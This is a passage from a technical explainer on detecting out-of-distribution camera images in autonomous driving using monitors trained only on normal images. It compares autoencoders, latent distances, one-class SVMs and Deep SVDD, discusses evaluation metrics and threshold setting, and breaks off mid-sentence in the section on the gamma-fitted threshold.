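# Detecting anomalous driving images without anomalous training examples

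## What a camera monitor does and why it learns from normal images alone

A camera monitor is a program that runs alongside a car's driving software and raises an alarm when the camera shows something unlike the images the software was trained on. The driving software gives no such warning by itself, because a neural network returns an output for any image, and a steering angle computed from an unfamiliar scene looks like any other.

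*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) gives an example from a driving simulator. DAVE-2, a lane-keeping network from NVIDIA, drove four laps of a test track. It drove normally in sunshine, which matched its training conditions, but stopped following the centre of the road in light rain. On the last lap, in heavy rain at night, it drove off the road while still producing steering angles. A separate monitor compared each camera image with the sunny training images. Its measure of unfamiliarity stayed low in sunshine, rose moderately in light rain and crossed the alarm threshold in heavy rain at night.

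The sunny images are *normal* (some authors write "nominal") because they come from the conditions the driving system was trained for. The images of heavy rain at night come from outside those conditions, so they are *anomalous*, or out-of-distribution (OOD).

### Where the monitor sits in the car

The monitor gives each camera image an anomaly score, a number that rises as the image looks less like the normal data. If the score exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. If a human driver is available, the alarm is a request to take over. Otherwise an automated procedure has to bring the car to a safe state. *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images* (Mosin, Staron and colleagues, 2022) describes this arrangement as a "safety cage", in which the car stops relying on its perception network and carries out predefined safe instructions.

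A research car at Clausthal University of Technology has most of these parts. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person lay down in a car park in the path of a Volkswagen ID.3 fitted with a camera monitor. The training data included pedestrians, but none lying on the ground. The monitor flagged the scene, which triggered an emergency stop and started a recording. After the team retrained the perception network on that recording, the same scene no longer set off the alarm. The design also includes a remote operator and an automatic switch, not yet tested, to a simpler perception system that groups laser-scanner points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. The car-park trial was a qualitative demonstration, so it did not measure the rate of misses or false alarms.

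In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) reviewed how such detectors fit into the safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. That argument covers only the *operational design domain*, the conditions the developers specified, such as road types and levels of rain. A monitor is meant to detect when the car has left those conditions. The review found only limited work on verifying these detectors in safety-critical settings. Very few papers reported running times, and even fewer considered the worst case, which matters because a car has to brake in time. Hodge and colleagues also warn against treating "unusual" as a synonym for "unsafe", so an alarm does not necessarily mean the car is in danger.

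### Changes in appearance and changes in content

An image can be anomalous because the scene looks different or because it contains something new. In *covariate shift*, the appearance changes, as when a familiar street is covered in fog or the system drives at night on a road it has only seen by day. The distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but p(y|x), the relation between an input and its correct label, stays the same, so the correct label for a car in fog is still "car".

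In *semantic shift* the content of the image changes, as when lost cargo lies on an ordinary road in normal daylight and the perception network has no category for it. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) test semantic and covariate shift separately in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. For covariate shift they use, among other sets, street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset with synthetic fog added. For semantic shift they use Lost and Found, a set of real road hazards photographed in conditions that match Cityscapes.

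A monitor needs different information to detect the two kinds of anomaly. Fog alters most of the picture, so a monitor can detect it from overall colour and texture. A box on the road may occupy a small patch of an otherwise normal image, and as Mosin and colleagues point out, only local information will reveal it. Good results on weather are therefore weak evidence that a monitor can detect obstacles.

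### Why anomalous examples are missing

*Supervised detection* trains a classifier to tell normal images from anomalous ones, using labelled examples of both. Hodge and colleagues note that it tends to beat the alternatives when the labels are good. For driving, however, anomalous images are hard to collect. Anomalous scenes are rare, and some of the most important ones are accidents or near-accidents, which nobody can responsibly stage in large numbers.

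*AD4AD*, a benchmark of anomaly detectors on road scenes (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026), describes the space of possible road hazards as "virtually unbounded". Even a well-funded collection would cover only the kinds of hazard that somebody thought of or happened to meet. A classifier trained on fog, snow and stray tyres may do poorly on a fallen power line. Stocco and Calzana add that if engineers knew the unexpected conditions in advance, they would use them to train a better driving network.

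*One-class learning* avoids the problem by fitting the detector to normal images only and flagging whatever differs from them. Normal images are plentiful because the driving system's own training set contains them. However, the detector has no information about which differences matter.

One approach that is easily confused with one-class learning trains the detector on substitute anomalies. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) builds on a method that models each known class as a bell-shaped distribution of feature values and draws "virtual outliers" from its low-probability edges. Other researchers collect unrelated pictures to use as substitutes. The substitutes give the detector examples to distinguish from normal data, but the designer chooses them, and the benefit depends on how closely real anomalies resemble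 them.

The other approach, fully unsupervised detection, accepts training data that already contains some unlabelled anomalies. Thousands of hours of road footage that nobody has checked frame by frame could easily contain some. *BAAF* (McIntosh and Albu, 2026) explains that a one-class detector fits its training data tightly, so it learns to treat these stray anomalies as normal and later misses similar ones. The method splits the data into separate bags, trains a detector on each and uses these detectors to screen the images they did not train on. A final detector then learns from the images that pass the screening. On a benchmark of industrial products with 10% anomalies in the training data, this raised the AUROC (a measure of how well scores separate the two groups, defined below) by an average of 0.171 across eight detectors.

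Researchers disagree on what to call learning from normal data alone. Hodge and colleagues call it semi-supervised, Keser and colleagues call it unsupervised, and McIntosh and Albu call it supervised because someone had to certify the training images as normal. It is safer to check what data a method used than to rely on the name.

### The basic autoencoder

The *autoencoder*, a common starting point for one-class monitors, is a neural network that compresses an image and then approximately rebuilds it. An encoder f turns the image x into a short list of numbers, the code z = f(x). A decoder g turns the code back into an image, x′ = g(z). The space of possible codes is the *latent space*.

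Compression forces the network to be selective. A colour image of 66 by 200 pixels, the size Stocco and Calzana fed to their driving networks, contains 39,600 numbers, and the code is usually far shorter than the image. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the *reconstruction error* small on normal images. The usual error is the mean squared difference over all W × H pixels and C colour channels:

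error(x) = (1 / WHC) × Σ (x − x′)²

The training needs no labels, because each image serves as its own target. A network trained only on images of sunny roads learns to rebuild them well. It should rebuild a rainy night badly, so the error can serve as the anomaly score. This isn't guaranteed, and Genilotti and colleagues note that autoencoders often rebuild anomalous regions surprisingly well. A monitor can also take its score from the code, among other options.

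### Measuring how well a monitor works

Suppose a monitor scores 100 normal and 10 anomalous images from 1 to 5. The numbers below are invented. The last three columns of each row show what happens if the monitor raises an alarm at that row's score or higher.

| Score | Normal images | Anomalous images | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 40% | 1% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 70% | 5% | 58% |
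| 3 | 15 | 2 | 90% | 20% | 31% |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 17% |
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 9% |

The *true positive rate* (TPR, also called recall) is the share of anomalous images that the monitor flags. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of normal images that it flags. With alarms at 4 and above, the monitor catches 7 of the 10 anomalous images and wrongly flags 5 of the 100 normal ones. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 7 out of 12, or 58%.

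Precision depends on the mix of images as well as on the monitor. If the same 10 anomalous images arrived among 1,000 normal ones, the 5% FPR would produce 50 false alarms and precision would drop to 12%. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In the original example, it peaks at 0.64, when the monitor raises an alarm at scores of 4 and above.

Two other measures cover all thresholds at once. *AUROC*, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, is the chance that a random anomalous image scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Comparing all 1,000 possible pairs in the table gives 0.93. *AUPR*, the area under the curve of precision against recall, is only about 0.57 for the same scores, because normal images outnumber anomalous ones and even a small FPR produces many false alarms. One detector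 in the benchmark by Genilotti and colleagues shows a similar gap between AUROC and performance at a single threshold, with an AUROC of 0.93 but an F1 score of 0.73.

*FPR95* is the FPR at the threshold where the TPR reaches 95%. With ten anomalous images, reaching 95% requires detecting all ten, so the monitor must raise an alarm at every score of 2 or higher, and FPR95 is 50%.

Many papers compute FPR95 the other way round, with normal images as the positive class. They set the threshold so that 95% of normal images pass, then report the share of anomalous images that also pass. In the table, the monitor then raises an alarm at scores of 4 and above and misses 3 of the 10 anomalous images, so FPR95 is 30% instead of 50% for the same scores. Becktor and colleagues found both versions in papers that cite one another without pointing out the difference. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution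 Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the reversed version, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still does.

Keser and colleagues use the reversed version as well. Their best FPR95 on Lost and Found, 0.16, means that the monitor misses 16% of the hazard images when it raises an alarm on 5% of normal images. Under the other definition, it would mean a 16% false-alarm rate with 95% of hazards caught. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because it stays the same when the classes are swapped and the scores reversed.

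### Three meanings of "no anomalous examples"

In a paper, detection "without anomalous examples" can mean that none were used for training, that none were used to set the threshold, or that none influenced the model before its final evaluation. Many papers meet only the first condition.

Genilotti and colleagues train their detectors on normal images only, but compute F1 at whichever threshold gives the best result on the test set. A real car has no labelled test set, so these F1 scores are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of performance on the road. Keser and colleagues also fit their monitor to normal data, but describe choosing the threshold with a few normal and a few anomalous samples. Their AUROC figures do not depend on that choice, but a working alarm would. Stocco and Calzana use no anomalous images for training or for the threshold, which they set from the scores of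 normal images and a chosen false-alarm rate.

Evaluation is more difficult because measuring a TPR requires anomalous images. The realistic requirement is that those images don't influence earlier decisions, including when to stop training. *Feasibility of Universal Anomaly Detection without Knowing the Abnormality in Medical Images* (2023) argues that validation should ideally use only normal images as well. The stopping point can change the results considerably, and earlier studies did not adequately explain how they chose it.

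Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, measured how much using test labels to select a model can raise its reported score. They studied detectors that train only on normal graphs and flag anomalous ones, such as unusual molecules. They audited 14 code bases besides the field's main benchmark and found that eight used test labels to select either the saved version of the model or its settings. Across the benchmark's 12 detectors and nine datasets, picking the saved version with the best test score raised the average AUROC by 5.12 points out of 100, compared with using the last version. The effect may differ for driving images, but a gap of that size would reorder many published rankings.

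## Anomaly scores learned from normal images

The basic autoencoder uses reconstruction error as its anomaly score. It also turns each image into a code, so a monitor can instead measure how far that code lies from the codes of normal images. Other monitors fit a boundary around the normal data and score an image by how far it falls outside that boundary. Each method assumes something about how anomalous images will score, but all of them train only on normal images, which cannot confirm those assumptions.

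### Reconstruction error

Reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between an image and the autoencoder's rebuilt version, works as an anomaly score only if the autoencoder rebuilds normal images more accurately than anomalous ones. Even then, an image with twice the error is not necessarily twice as likely to be anomalous. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, warns against treating the error as a calibrated probability.

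The length of the code also matters. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deep One-Class Classification* that an autoencoder that did not compress at all would copy its input, including any anomalies. At the other extreme, a network that reduced every image to the same value could do no better than output the average training image. The best length is in between, and a developer without anomalous images has no direct way to find it.

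Some newer methods keep the comparison but change how they produce the second image. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes "restoration" methods, which alter an image until it fits the normal distribution and then compare it with the original. Diffusion models alter the image by adding some noise and then removing it.

### Distance and density in the latent space

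A monitor can also ignore the rebuilt image and look only at the code z = f(x). The simplest score is the distance from z to the average code of the normal training images, μ. Ordinary distance treats every direction alike, although normal codes usually vary more in some directions than in others. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this:

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ))

S, the covariance matrix of the normal codes, holds the variance of each number in the code and the covariance of each pair. Suppose a code has two uncorrelated numbers that both average 0, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The codes (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at an ordinary distance of 3 from the average. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 3, because a value of 3 is common for the first number and rare for the second.

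This score relies on normal codes forming one roughly elliptical cloud and anomalous codes falling outside it. If the training data included both day and night driving, the codes might form two clouds, and the average could lie in the empty space between them.

Density scores estimate how common similar images or codes are in the normal data and treat rare ones as anomalous, so the normal data need not form a single cloud. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) can provide this estimate. Its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code, and training keeps these distributions close to a simple one chosen in advance. The trained VAE gives a lower bound on log p(x), the log-likelihood of an image x under the model, and the anomaly score is the negative of this bound.

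*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the best possible score if anomalies are uniformly distributed. The ideal ranking orders images by p_anomalous(x) / p_normal(x). If anomalies are equally likely everywhere, the numerator is constant and the ranking depends only on the density of normal data. Road anomalies are not uniformly distributed, since a picture of an overturned lorry on a motorway looks mostly like a picture of ordinary traffic. The paper also cites earlier reports that likelihood often fails in practice.

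### A boundary around the normal data

The *one-class support vector machine* (one-class SVM) looks for a region that contains most of the normal data, without modelling how that data is distributed. In *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) aimed to find a simple region for which the probability that a new normal example falls outside is at most a preset value, ν.

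The method maps each input x to a set of features φ(x). It then looks for a flat surface that separates most of the n training points from the origin, with as wide a margin as possible:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1 / νn) Σ ξᵢ

subject to ⟨w, φ(xᵢ)⟩ ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here w sets the direction of the surface and ρ sets its offset from the origin. Double bars denote the length of a vector. The penalty ξᵢ is positive only for training points on the wrong side of the surface. The anomaly score of a new image x is ρ − ⟨w, φ(x)⟩, which is positive when the image falls on the wrong side.

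In practice, the program uses a *kernel*, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, instead of computing φ(x) directly. The score depends on how similar the new input is to certain training examples, called *support vectors*. With the widely used Gaussian kernel, the flat surface in feature space becomes a curved boundary around the original data.

The parameter ν, between 0 and 1, sets an upper limit on the share of training points outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share on or outside it. With 1,000 training images and ν = 0.05, at most 50 images fall outside the boundary and at least 50 fall on or outside it. A user who suspects that some training images are anomalous can set ν to the suspected share of anomalies.

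Ruff and colleagues note that the method's computation grows at least with the square of the number of training examples, and the finished detector must store its support vectors. Developers therefore often apply the method to short codes from a neural network instead of raw pixels.

A close relative, support vector data description (SVDD), encloses the data in the smallest possible sphere. With a Gaussian kernel it is equivalent to the one-class SVM. *Deep SVDD*, the method Ruff and colleagues introduced, replaces the fixed features with a neural network and trains it to place normal images close to a fixed centre c. The simpler of its two versions minimises the average squared distance to the centre, plus a penalty on large weights:

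minimise (1 / n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ / 2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²

W is the set of all the network's weights, Wˡ is the weights of layer l, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The anomaly score is the squared distance from the network's output to the centre, s(x) = ‖φ(x; W) − c‖². To map varied normal images close together, the network has to extract their common features. The method assumes that anomalous images lack these features and are therefore mapped further from the centre.

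This training objective has a trivial solution in which the network maps every image to c. The average distance is then zero, but the detector is useless. Ruff and colleagues call this "hypersphere collapse". To avoid it, they fix c before training, at the average output of the untrained or pretrained network. They also remove the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. With bias terms, training can set a layer's weights to zero so that it outputs the same values for every image, which later layers can turn into c. Activation functions that level off at a non-zero value, such as the sigmoid, can lead to collapse in a similar way. Two years later, *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) still described how to prevent collapse as a recurring question.

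A detector that has not collapsed can still have a poor boundary. Training pulls normal images towards the centre but does not make them fill the sphere evenly. *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection* (2023) points out that the sphere can contain large regions with no normal data. An anomalous image that lands in one of these regions gets a low anomaly score.

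Ruff and colleagues compared the methods on two standard image sets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They treated each of the ten classes in turn as normal and the other nine as anomalous. Averaging their AUROC figures over the ten classes gives:

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, reconstruction error | 0.90 | 0.59 |
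| One-class SVM | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Deep SVDD, simpler version | 0.95 | 0.65 |

Deep SVDD clearly beat the much older SVM on digits but only matched it on photographs. The SVM had a small advantage because the team tuned its kernel on a tenth of the test data. The SVM did better than Deep SVDD on deer, frogs and trucks. Many truck pictures show street below and sky above, and the deer and frog pictures have similar overall colours, so local detail may have helped little. On birds, no method in the table scored above 0.51, which is close to guessing.

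The team also ran a small test with German stop signs, using 20 signs altered to fool a classifier as the anomalies. Deep SVDD reached 0.80 and the autoencoder 0.79, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

### Whether autoencoders rebuild anomalies badly

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, tested the assumption behind reconstruction error. They trained autoencoders on a single MNIST digit and tested them on the others. An autoencoder trained only on zeros, with a 16-number code, reconstructed some other digits with less error than at least 48% of the zeros in the test set. A monitor using reconstruction error alone would have to flag about half of all normal images to catch those digits.

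The same autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.979. An anomaly score can therefore perform very well on average and still fail to detect a group of anomalies at any usable threshold.

Denouden and colleagues suggest that these images lie close to the surface of images that the decoder can produce, but on a part of it far from any training example. Reconstruction error measures only the distance from the surface, so they added the Mahalanobis distance of the code:

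score(x) = α × D(f(x)) + β × error(x)

The weight α is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the Mahalanobis distance on held-out normal images, and β is calculated in the same way from the reconstruction error. This keeps either part from dominating the anomaly score and requires no anomalous images.

The combined score raised AUROC for eight of the ten digits, for example from 0.861 to 0.912 when 3 was the normal digit. For 1 it made almost no difference, and for 5 it lowered AUROC from 0.920 to 0.802. For each digit, the comparison uses the code length at which plain reconstruction error did best on the test set, something a developer without anomalous images could not know. The results for digit 2 show how much the length matters:

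| Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.872 | 0.820 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 256 | 0.699 | 0.787 |
| 798 | 0.652 | 0.599 |

Reconstruction error alone became much worse at detecting anomalies as the code grew from 4 numbers to 64, while the combined score stayed above 0.91. Adding the latent distance may therefore help here mainly because a poor choice of code length then does less harm, though it no longer helped with very long codes.

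Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, give a mathematical account of the failure. They begin with a linear autoencoder, which has no activation functions and keeps only a few directions of variation. Let the columns of a matrix V be those directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that VᵀV is the identity matrix. With the data centred on zero, encoding multiplies an image by V and decoding multiplies the code by Vᵀ. Now take any image made up only of the kept directions, a = cVᵀ. Its rebuilt version is

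aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

so the error is exactly zero. The entries of c can be as large as one likes, which means that a can lie arbitrarily far from every training image and still look perfectly normal to the monitor.

Practical autoencoders are nonlinear, but many use the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Bouman and Heskes argue that no further units switch on or off beyond the edge of the training data, so the network can behave linearly there. Sigmoid units are less prone to this problem but are harder to train in deep networks.

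Real pixel values have a limited range, which rules out the most extreme cases. The problem still appeared in a convolutional autoencoder whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. Bouman and Heskes trained it on the digits 4, 5 and 7 with a two-dimensional latent space, then searched that space and decoded a point well away from the codes of normal images. The resulting image resembled none of the three digits, yet its reconstruction error was 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the training image with the lowest error.

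They made this image with the decoder, so the experiment does not show how often a camera would capture a similar one. The failure also depended on the random starting weights and the choice of digits, and it sometimes appeared or disappeared from one pass through the training data to the next. Two monitors built to the same design could therefore miss different anomalies.

Latent distance does not always solve the problem either. In a second experiment, with 0 and 1 as the normal digits, a badly drawn mixture of the two had an error of 0.022, while every training image had an error of at least 1.61. The mixture's code lay where the two groups of normal codes meet, so its distance from their common average is probably also small.

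Bouman and Heskes recommend that before relying on an autoencoder, developers search for images far from the normal data that it still reconstructs well. A grid search is enough for a two-number code, and they suggest using optimisation for longer codes. The search needs no anomalous examples, but finding no such images would not prove that the monitor can detect every anomaly.

### Fog and city streets

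Anomaly detection on driving images worked much better when the whole scene changed. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, trained a VAE on 8,413 images of highway driving in sunshine from the Pro-SiVIC simulator (a table in the paper lists 7,629). They reduced the images to 320 by 192 pixels and used the VAE's likelihood bound as the anomaly score. The normal test set contained 787 other highway images. One set of anomalies was the same 787 images with fog added, and the other was 488 city scenes.

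AUROC was 1 for both sets, so every anomalous image scored higher than every normal one. The city scenes' scores were closer to the normal scores than the foggy images' scores were, but AUROC cannot reflect this difference once the separation is complete. An AUROC of 1 means that a perfect threshold existed for these images, but a developer might not have found it.

The foggy images were copies of the normal ones with fog added, so the fog must have caused the difference in scores. But the test was easy, because fog changed a large part of each picture and the normal data covered only one type of road in one type of weather.

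*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) also used a change in the weather, in a test closer to real operation. It computed anomaly scores with a VAE and with Deep SVDD while a simulated car drove in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The anomaly was rain heavy enough to disturb the car's distance estimates and possibly cause a collision. The monitor raised very few false alarms, reacted in less than a second, and had a running time comparable to that of the network it supervised.

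### Vehicles on an empty highway

Mosin and colleagues, at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology, chose an anomaly that leaves most of the image unchanged. They treated images of an empty highway as normal and any image with a vehicle as anomalous. This definition is artificial because a real highway driving system would train on images of traffic, but it gives a clear test of whether a monitor can detect an unfamiliar object.

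An anomaly that covers only a small part of the picture is harder to detect when the score is the average error over the whole picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an autoencoder rebuilds every part of an empty road with a mean squared error of 0.01. If fog raises the error to 0.10 across the picture, the score rises tenfold. If a car raises it to 0.10 in only 2% of the picture, the score becomes 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0118, an increase of 18%. Ordinary differences between empty roads, such as more trees, could easily raise the score as much. Many newer detectors, including those in the benchmark by Genilotti and colleagues, score each pixel separately, so they can show where the anomaly is.

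Mosin and colleagues compared two scores from the same autoencoder. One was the reconstruction error. For the other, they averaged each of the 512 feature maps at the narrowest layer and fitted a one-class SVM to the resulting 512-number codes of normal images.

They began with a pilot study on KITTI, a set of real road photographs. They trained an autoencoder on 266 images of empty road and tested it on another 57, plus 31 with vehicles. The AUROC was 0.613 for reconstruction error and 0.471 for its code, so neither did much better than guessing. The autoencoder made large errors at the edges of trees, and it rebuilt a road with a silver car about as well as an empty one. A red car produced a different pattern of errors, so the team suspected that colour mattered.

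They then moved to Pro-SiVIC, the simulator in which the VAE had separated fog and city streets perfectly. This time they had 256 training images and tested on 100 empty roads and 31 roads with vehicles. To study colour, they repeated the test after repainting the yellow vehicles grey, and once more with every image in greyscale and a newly trained autoencoder. The AUROC figures were:

| Images | Reconstruction error | One-class SVM on the code |
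|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 0.976 | 0.954 |
| Yellow vehicles repainted grey | 0.947 | 0.954 |
| All images in greyscale | 0.727 | 0.871 |

A summary table in the paper gives slightly different values for the altered images, such as 0.703 instead of 0.727, but the pattern is the same. Reconstruction error depended heavily on vehicles differing in colour from the road. In one image, repainting a single yellow car grey lowered the reconstruction error from 0.2457 to 0.1007, while the score from the code hardly changed (0.1713 to 0.1662). Henriksson and colleagues had proposed that a monitor should give the same result when only the colour of the surrounding traffic changes, a standard that only the score from the code met.

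The advantage of the code disappeared in CARLA, whose images have more detailed lighting, reflections and vehicles. The team trained on 389 images and tested on 48 empty roads and 50 with vehicles. The best AUROC for the code was only 0.678. Reconstruction error reached 0.993, but the result depended on the network's size and on whether it had *skip connections*, which carry information from the encoder to the decoder without passing through the code. After 1,000 passes through the training data, reconstruction error gave these AUROC figures:

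| Autoencoder | Without skip connections | With skip connections |
|---|---|---|
| Small (3 million parameters) | 0.929 | 0.525 |
| Large (22 million parameters) | 0.332 | 0.993 |

An AUROC of 0.332 means that empty roads usually scored higher than roads with vehicles, so the monitor did worse than chance. Mosin and colleagues attribute the large network's improvement to better training, since skip connections help a network rebuild normal images accurately. That does not explain why the same change made the small network much worse. One might also expect skip connections to hurt detection in general, because they let anomalies bypass the compression that is supposed to filter them out.

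Longer training helped reconstruction error in CARLA for only two of the four designs, although the paper concludes that it helps in general. The large network without skip connections scored 0.884 after 50 passes but 0.332 after 1,000, even though its reconstructions of normal images had improved. Four autoencoders from *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, the 2019 simulator study by Stocco and colleagues, scored from 0.046 to 0.903 on the same images.

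The 0.993 is therefore the best of a dozen results that ranged from almost 0 to almost 1, and the team used the anomalous test images to identify it. A developer with only normal images could have ended up with any of these autoencoders, and the training error would have given little indication of a poor choice.

### How much depends on one test image

The test sets were also very small. Pro-SiVIC had 31 anomalous images, so each one accounts for 3.2 percentage points of TPR. If the images were independent, a monitor that missed 9% of vehicles on average would still catch all 31 about one time in twenty, but frames from a simulated drive may not be independent.

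Mosin and colleagues give an example that shows how much a single image can matter. Using reconstruction error on the original colours, they compared two thresholds:

| Threshold | Vehicle images flagged (of 31) | Empty roads flagged (of 100) | TPR | FPR | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0514 | 31 | 61 | 100% | 61% | 66% |
| 0.061 | 30 | 5 | 97% | 5% | 14% |

Raising the threshold removed 56 false alarms but missed one vehicle. The paper argues that a car needs a monitor that catches every anomaly, so it judges the two scores mainly by their FPR at 100% TPR. By that measure, the code looks far better than reconstruction error (13% against 61%). But the anomalous image with the lowest score alone determines this figure. Without that image, reconstruction error's FPR would have been about 5%.

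The last column of the table is not in the paper, which wrongly uses the FPR as the share of alarms that are false. The FPR is the share of *normal images* that the monitor flags. The paper states that with an FPR of 61%, 61% of the images flagged as anomalous will be false alarms. At the lower threshold, 61 alarms were false and 31 were correct, so 66% were false. For the code, 13 of the 44 alarms were false, or 30%, rather than the 13% stated in the paper. On a real road, where anomalies are much rarer than in this test set, a far larger share of alarms would be false at the same FPR.

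A developer could have found the threshold of 0.061 without any images of vehicles, by looking for the score that 5% of empty road images exceed. The developer would still have needed the anomalous images to learn that this threshold catches 30 of the 31 vehicles.

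## Setting the threshold from a false-alarm budget

A developer can set a threshold using only normal images, because the false-alarm rate depends only on them. The developer chooses a false-alarm budget ε, the share of normal images that the monitor may wrongly flag, and sets the threshold θ to the score that this share of normal images exceeds.

Even a small budget can produce many alarms. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so with ε = 0.01 the monitor would flag about 360 an hour on an uneventful drive. Many would come close together, so the driver would notice fewer separate alarms. To flag only three or four images an hour, the developer would need ε = 0.0001.

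### Three ways to calculate the threshold

The *empirical quantile* is computed from the scores of normal images that the monitor did not train on. With 1,000 such images and ε = 0.05, the developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and places the threshold just above the 950th, so that 50 images exceed it. This method requires no formula for the distribution of scores, but it assumes that future normal images resemble the held-out ones. It also works poorly for very small budgets. With ε = 0.0001, only one normal image in 10,000 should exceed the threshold, and 1,000 images give almost no information about where that threshold lies.

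A *fitted distribution* can extend beyond the highest score in the data. The developer chooses a family of curves, finds the one that best matches the scores and reads the threshold from it. Stocco and colleagues used this method in SelfOracle, the monitor from their simulator study. They point out that normal data contains few high scores, so a direct count can give a false-alarm rate of zero when the true rate is small but not zero. The curve can estimate that small rate, but only if the rarest scores follow the same formula as the common ones, which is hard to check because the rarest scores have the least data.

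A *conformal p-value* compares each new image with a calibration set of n normal images kept out of training:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / n

If 12 of 1,000 calibration images score at least as high as the new image, p is 0.012. The monitor raises an alarm when p is below ε. For a single image, this gives almost the same threshold as the empirical quantile, but with a guarantee. If the new image and the calibration images are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, a normal image sets off an alarm with probability at most ε. This holds for any anomaly score, however it is distributed. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that the anomalies can also come from arbitrary distributions.

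For the guarantee to hold at every ε, the formula needs a correction that adds 1 to both the count and n. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/(n + 1), so the monitor cannot work with a budget below about 0.8% with 127 calibration images, or below about 0.05% with 2,040. Without the correction, an image that scores higher than the whole calibration set gets a p-value of 0 and sets off an alarm at any ε. With 127 calibration images, about one normal image in 128 would set off such an alarm.

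The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have collected, so the false-alarm rate with one particular set can be higher or lower. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that with ε = 0.01 the actual rate can exceed 0.015 even with 1,600 calibration images. If no two scores are equal, this happens with about 3% of calibration sets of that size. All the p-values on a drive are computed from the same calibration set, which makes them dependent on one another, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. An unlucky set therefore raises the false-alarm rate for as long as the monitor uses it.

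Anomalies hidden in the calibration set usually make the threshold higher than it needs to be, so the monitor misses more anomalies. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 calibration images are anomalous and all of them score above the threshold. With ε = 0.05, 50 images lie above the threshold, so only 20 of the 970 normal images do, and the true false-alarm rate is about 2%. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that contamination often has this effect in practice. If the hidden anomalies score lower than normal images, the false-alarm rate can instead rise above ε.

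### The gamma curve in SelfOracle

SelfOracle's anomaly score is the reconstruction error, and the choice of a gamma distribution comes from a simple model of that error. Stocco and colleagues assume that the difference between each pixel value and its rebuilt version follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The square of such a difference has a gamma distribution with shape 1/2. The sum of k independent squares with equal variance has a gamma distribution with shape k/2, and dividing by the number of pixel values only changes its scale. The density of an error e is

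f(e) = (β^α / Γ(α)) × e^(α−1) × exp(−βe)

Here α is the shape, β is the rate and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The mean is α/β and the standard deviation is √α/β.

The model is only approximate, because some pixels are harder to rebuild than others, which gives their errors different variances, and the errors of neighbouring pixels tend to rise together. If all 39,600 values in an image had independent errors of equal variance, the gamma shape parameter would be 19,800 and the score would hardly differ between images. In the paper's example, with a VAE and images for the DAVE-2 driving network, the fitted shape is 15. The gamma curve may still describe the scores well, but the pixel model does not explain why.

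To fit the curve, SelfOracle looks for the α and β that make the observed errors most probable. With ē as the average error, the solution satisfies

β = α / ē

log α − ψ(α) = log ē − average of log e

where ψ is the derivative of log Γ. The second equation has no exact solution in simple terms, but Newton's method finds α in a few steps. Both versions of the paper define β as a rate and then print β = ē/α, which is the formula for a scale, the inverse of a rate. A reader who copies the formulas could therefore end up with a meaningless threshold.

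The example has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the mean error is about 0.038. The threshold is

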